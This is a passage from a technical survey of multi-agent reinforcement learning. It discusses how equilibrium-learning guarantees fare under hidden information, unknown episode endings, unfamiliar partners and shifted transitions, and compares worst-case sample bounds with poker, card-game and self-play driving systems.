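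| System | Players | Training | Main evaluation | Deviation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solly | 3 | billions of hands | matches with humans and language models | yes, gain of about 0.25 per round |
| Dou Dizhu program | 3 | 2.65 billion steps | matches with earlier programs | only in two-player games |
| Gigaflow | up to 150 | over a trillion transitions | benchmarks and distance between incidents | not reported in the main evaluation |
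| Tartu models | 32 | 57 and 630 years of driving | benchmarks and inspection of failures | not reported in the main evaluation |

### States that players cannot fully see

The learning theorems assume that every player observes the current state and that the states either are few enough to visit repeatedly or have suitable features. The first assumption fails for drivers, who can't see other drivers' intentions or what is behind a lorry, and for card players, who can't see each other's hands.

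Suppose the ten boats see only a sonar reading with 20 possible values, which is often wrong by a level or two. The best action may then depend on every past reading and action. By the tenth season, a boat could have any of 20^10 · 5^9 histories, about 2 × 10^19, and V-learning would need a separate bandit algorithm for each. Each boat also has its own readings, so the boats no longer have a common state at which to learn one small game.

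Stronger results exist for two-player zero-sum games. Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps regret low separately in each situation a player can distinguish, and the average of its policies converges to a Nash equilibrium. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that at least one of the policies its method produces along the way comes close to a Nash equilibrium of a slightly altered game. Neither guarantee extends to arbitrary games with many players.

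A practical remedy is to train with more information than the players will have later. In Fan and Farina's method, the network that estimates values receives all the cards, while each player's policy receives only that player's own. This makes the estimates more accurate without giving the policies information they will lack in real games. Some systems also give the policy a memory, as Sisask and colleagues do in one of their two models.

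*Pictura* (2026) presents a driving simulator that renders the scene from each vehicle's point of view, so policies can train with the blocked views that a real driver has. The simulator builds on software that supports more than a thousand vehicles in one environment.

### Unknown endings and plays that cannot restart

A policy trained for a fixed number of steps may behave badly near the end. For example, boats may empty the bay in what they believe is the last season. Sisask and colleagues cut training into episodes of 20, 30 or 40 seconds, but when an episode ends they add the network's estimate of the reward the vehicle would still have collected, so training still takes into account what happens after the cutoff. *Pictura* instead gives a vehicle a new destination whenever it reaches the old one, so that driving continues. Neither method comes with a proof that the players reach an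 equilibrium.

Real systems also rarely allow restarts. With one season a year, the ten million episodes in V-learning's bound would take 100 million years in a real bay. Policies are therefore usually trained in simulation, but then the simulator's errors become errors in the policy.

Another option is to learn from existing records. Chen and colleagues note that these may not cover enough situations and may come from policies quite different from the one to be learned. Learning an equilibrium also requires records of what happens when players deviate from it. If two boats have always taken turns fishing heavily, their logbooks cannot show what happens when both fish heavily in the same season.

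### Other players who follow different rules

The guarantees for learning a CCE efficiently require all players to run compatible algorithms and follow the resulting policy. This happens automatically in Gigaflow, where one network controls every player, but not on a real road. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play may behave differently from people and fail to coordinate safely with them.

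Sisask and colleagues observed such failures even among simulated drivers. A vehicle controlled by their policy sometimes pulled out to pass another while a third, controlled by the test simulator's fixed rules, was approaching. The passing and oncoming vehicles braked in time, but neither moved again. Standstills of various kinds ended about 17% of the test drives.

One remedy is to train with more varied partners. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues randomly vary how much each road user cares about collisions, traffic lights and comfort, and hide these settings from the others, so every vehicle has to cope with cautious drivers and some who ignore red lights. *SPACeR* instead rewards policies for resembling a model of human driving. These methods prepare a policy for the kinds of behaviour the designers included, but not for an opponent who looks for its weaknesses.

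### Transitions that change after training

If the probability of any set of next states shifts by at most η, a policy's total reward over ten seasons changes by at most 45η, as with errors in estimated transitions. This applies both to a player who obeys and to one who deviates, so a player's possible gain from deviating rises by at most 90η. An ε-approximate equilibrium with ε = 1 therefore has an error of at most 1.9 if η = 0.01, but if η = 0.1 the bound is 10, which is too large to guarantee anything.

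Players who expect larger changes can aim for a robust equilibrium, in which each player's payoff is the worst that any transitions within a chosen distance σ of the estimated ones could produce. Earlier methods had bounds that contained the product of the players' action counts. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) replaced the product with a sum by changing what the worst case applies to.

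Suppose boat 1 fishes heavily in the bay's first season and boat 2 does so half the time. The bay survives with probability 0.8 or 0.1, depending on what boat 2 does, so the average is 0.45. Let σ be 0.2. Under the earlier definition, each probability falls separately, to 0.6 and 0, and the average is 0.3. Under the new definition, the average falls by 0.2, to 0.25. Boat 1 then needs to estimate only the average result of each of its own actions, as in Q-FTRL.

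Shi and colleagues' algorithm finds an ε-approximate robust CCE with at most

H⁶ · S · ΣA_i · min(H, 1/σ) / ε⁴ samples,

leaving out constants and logarithms. If players use different distances, σ is the smallest of them. For the ten boats with σ = 0.1 and ε = 1, this is 10 billion samples, compared with 1.95 trillion for the better of the earlier bounds. The earlier bound grows only like 1/ε², so it is smaller for ε below about 0.07. The two methods solve different problems, however, because their definitions of the worst case differ. The new algorithm also needs a simulator of the original game, and its guarantee does not cover changes larger than σ.

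Sisask and colleagues used a simpler remedy, a simulator that multiplies each vehicle's steering and acceleration by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1 and varies the grip of the road. Policies trained without the random factors made no meaningful progress in a second simulator because they steered too much or too little. This kind of training improves average performance over the chosen variations, whereas a robust equilibrium protects against the worst of them.

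### Whether worst-case bounds overstate the cost

The driving systems train with far less data than the theorems require. Each vehicle in the Tartu models chooses among 91 combinations of steering and acceleration, so 32 vehicles have about 5 × 10^62 joint actions. Even if the whole city had only one state, V-learning's bound would be about 250 billion episodes, for 30-second episodes and an error of a tenth of the maximum total reward. The model with the most experience trained on 630 years of driving, which is fewer than 700 million 30-second episodes.

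One explanation is that typical games are much easier than the worst case. The best evidence comes from two-player zero-sum games in which players have hidden information. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) measured exact exploitability in five such games, each with between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish. They trained seven algorithms, with 7,000 runs in total. Each run lasted ten million steps, which is less than one step per situation in three of the games.

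Rudolph and colleagues found that simple policy-gradient methods such as PPO did at least as well as four methods with closer ties to game theory. Many researchers had expected PPO to fail because plain self-play can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. PPO worked when the training gave enough weight to randomising and limited the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five test games are similar and that the other methods might do better with different settings or longer training.

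These experiments do not show that games with many players are easy. Two-player zero-sum games lack the obstacles that make general games hard, since efficient algorithms can find a Nash equilibrium even in the worst case. Solly's results are more relevant because the attackers' gain fell from 1.0 to 0.25 in a three-player game for which its training method has no guarantee. But that is one small game, and the true gain may be higher than 0.25.

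Loose proofs could also explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues write that sharp results on sample complexity exist only for relatively basic settings. A large upper bound may therefore result from limits in the analysis, even if no game needs that much data.

The other explanation is that practical systems succeed at something other than finding an equilibrium. Matches against particular opponents can hide serious weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues trained a program to play a small poker game, and it lost by 0.72 per game to a much stronger program. The best possible opponent would have won 2.39 per game against it, slightly more than it would win against a program that plays at random. Dewey and colleagues chose matches with humans as their main measure partly because an equilibrium strategy may not win when the other players are not following the same equilibrium.

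Driving may also be easier because nobody wants to crash, so the players' interests largely coincide. A policy can make traffic safe even if a pushy driver could save time by relying on everybody else to brake. The long distances between incidents in Gigaflow do not rule out such an advantage, because they were measured in traffic where all vehicles use the same policy.

A deviation test on the driving policy would help decide between the two explanations. The tester would hold the other vehicles' policy fixed and train one vehicle with the same reward settings as the driver it replaces, then repeat this for cautious and aggressive settings. Gigaflow processes 4.4 billion transitions an hour, so even if only one vehicle in 150 were learning, it would collect about 29 million transitions an hour, or 700 million a day. A large gain in reward would show that the policy is far from an equilibrium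 despite its safety record. If several different learners gained almost nothing, that would suggest that the worst-case bounds greatly overstate how hard it is to learn to drive.
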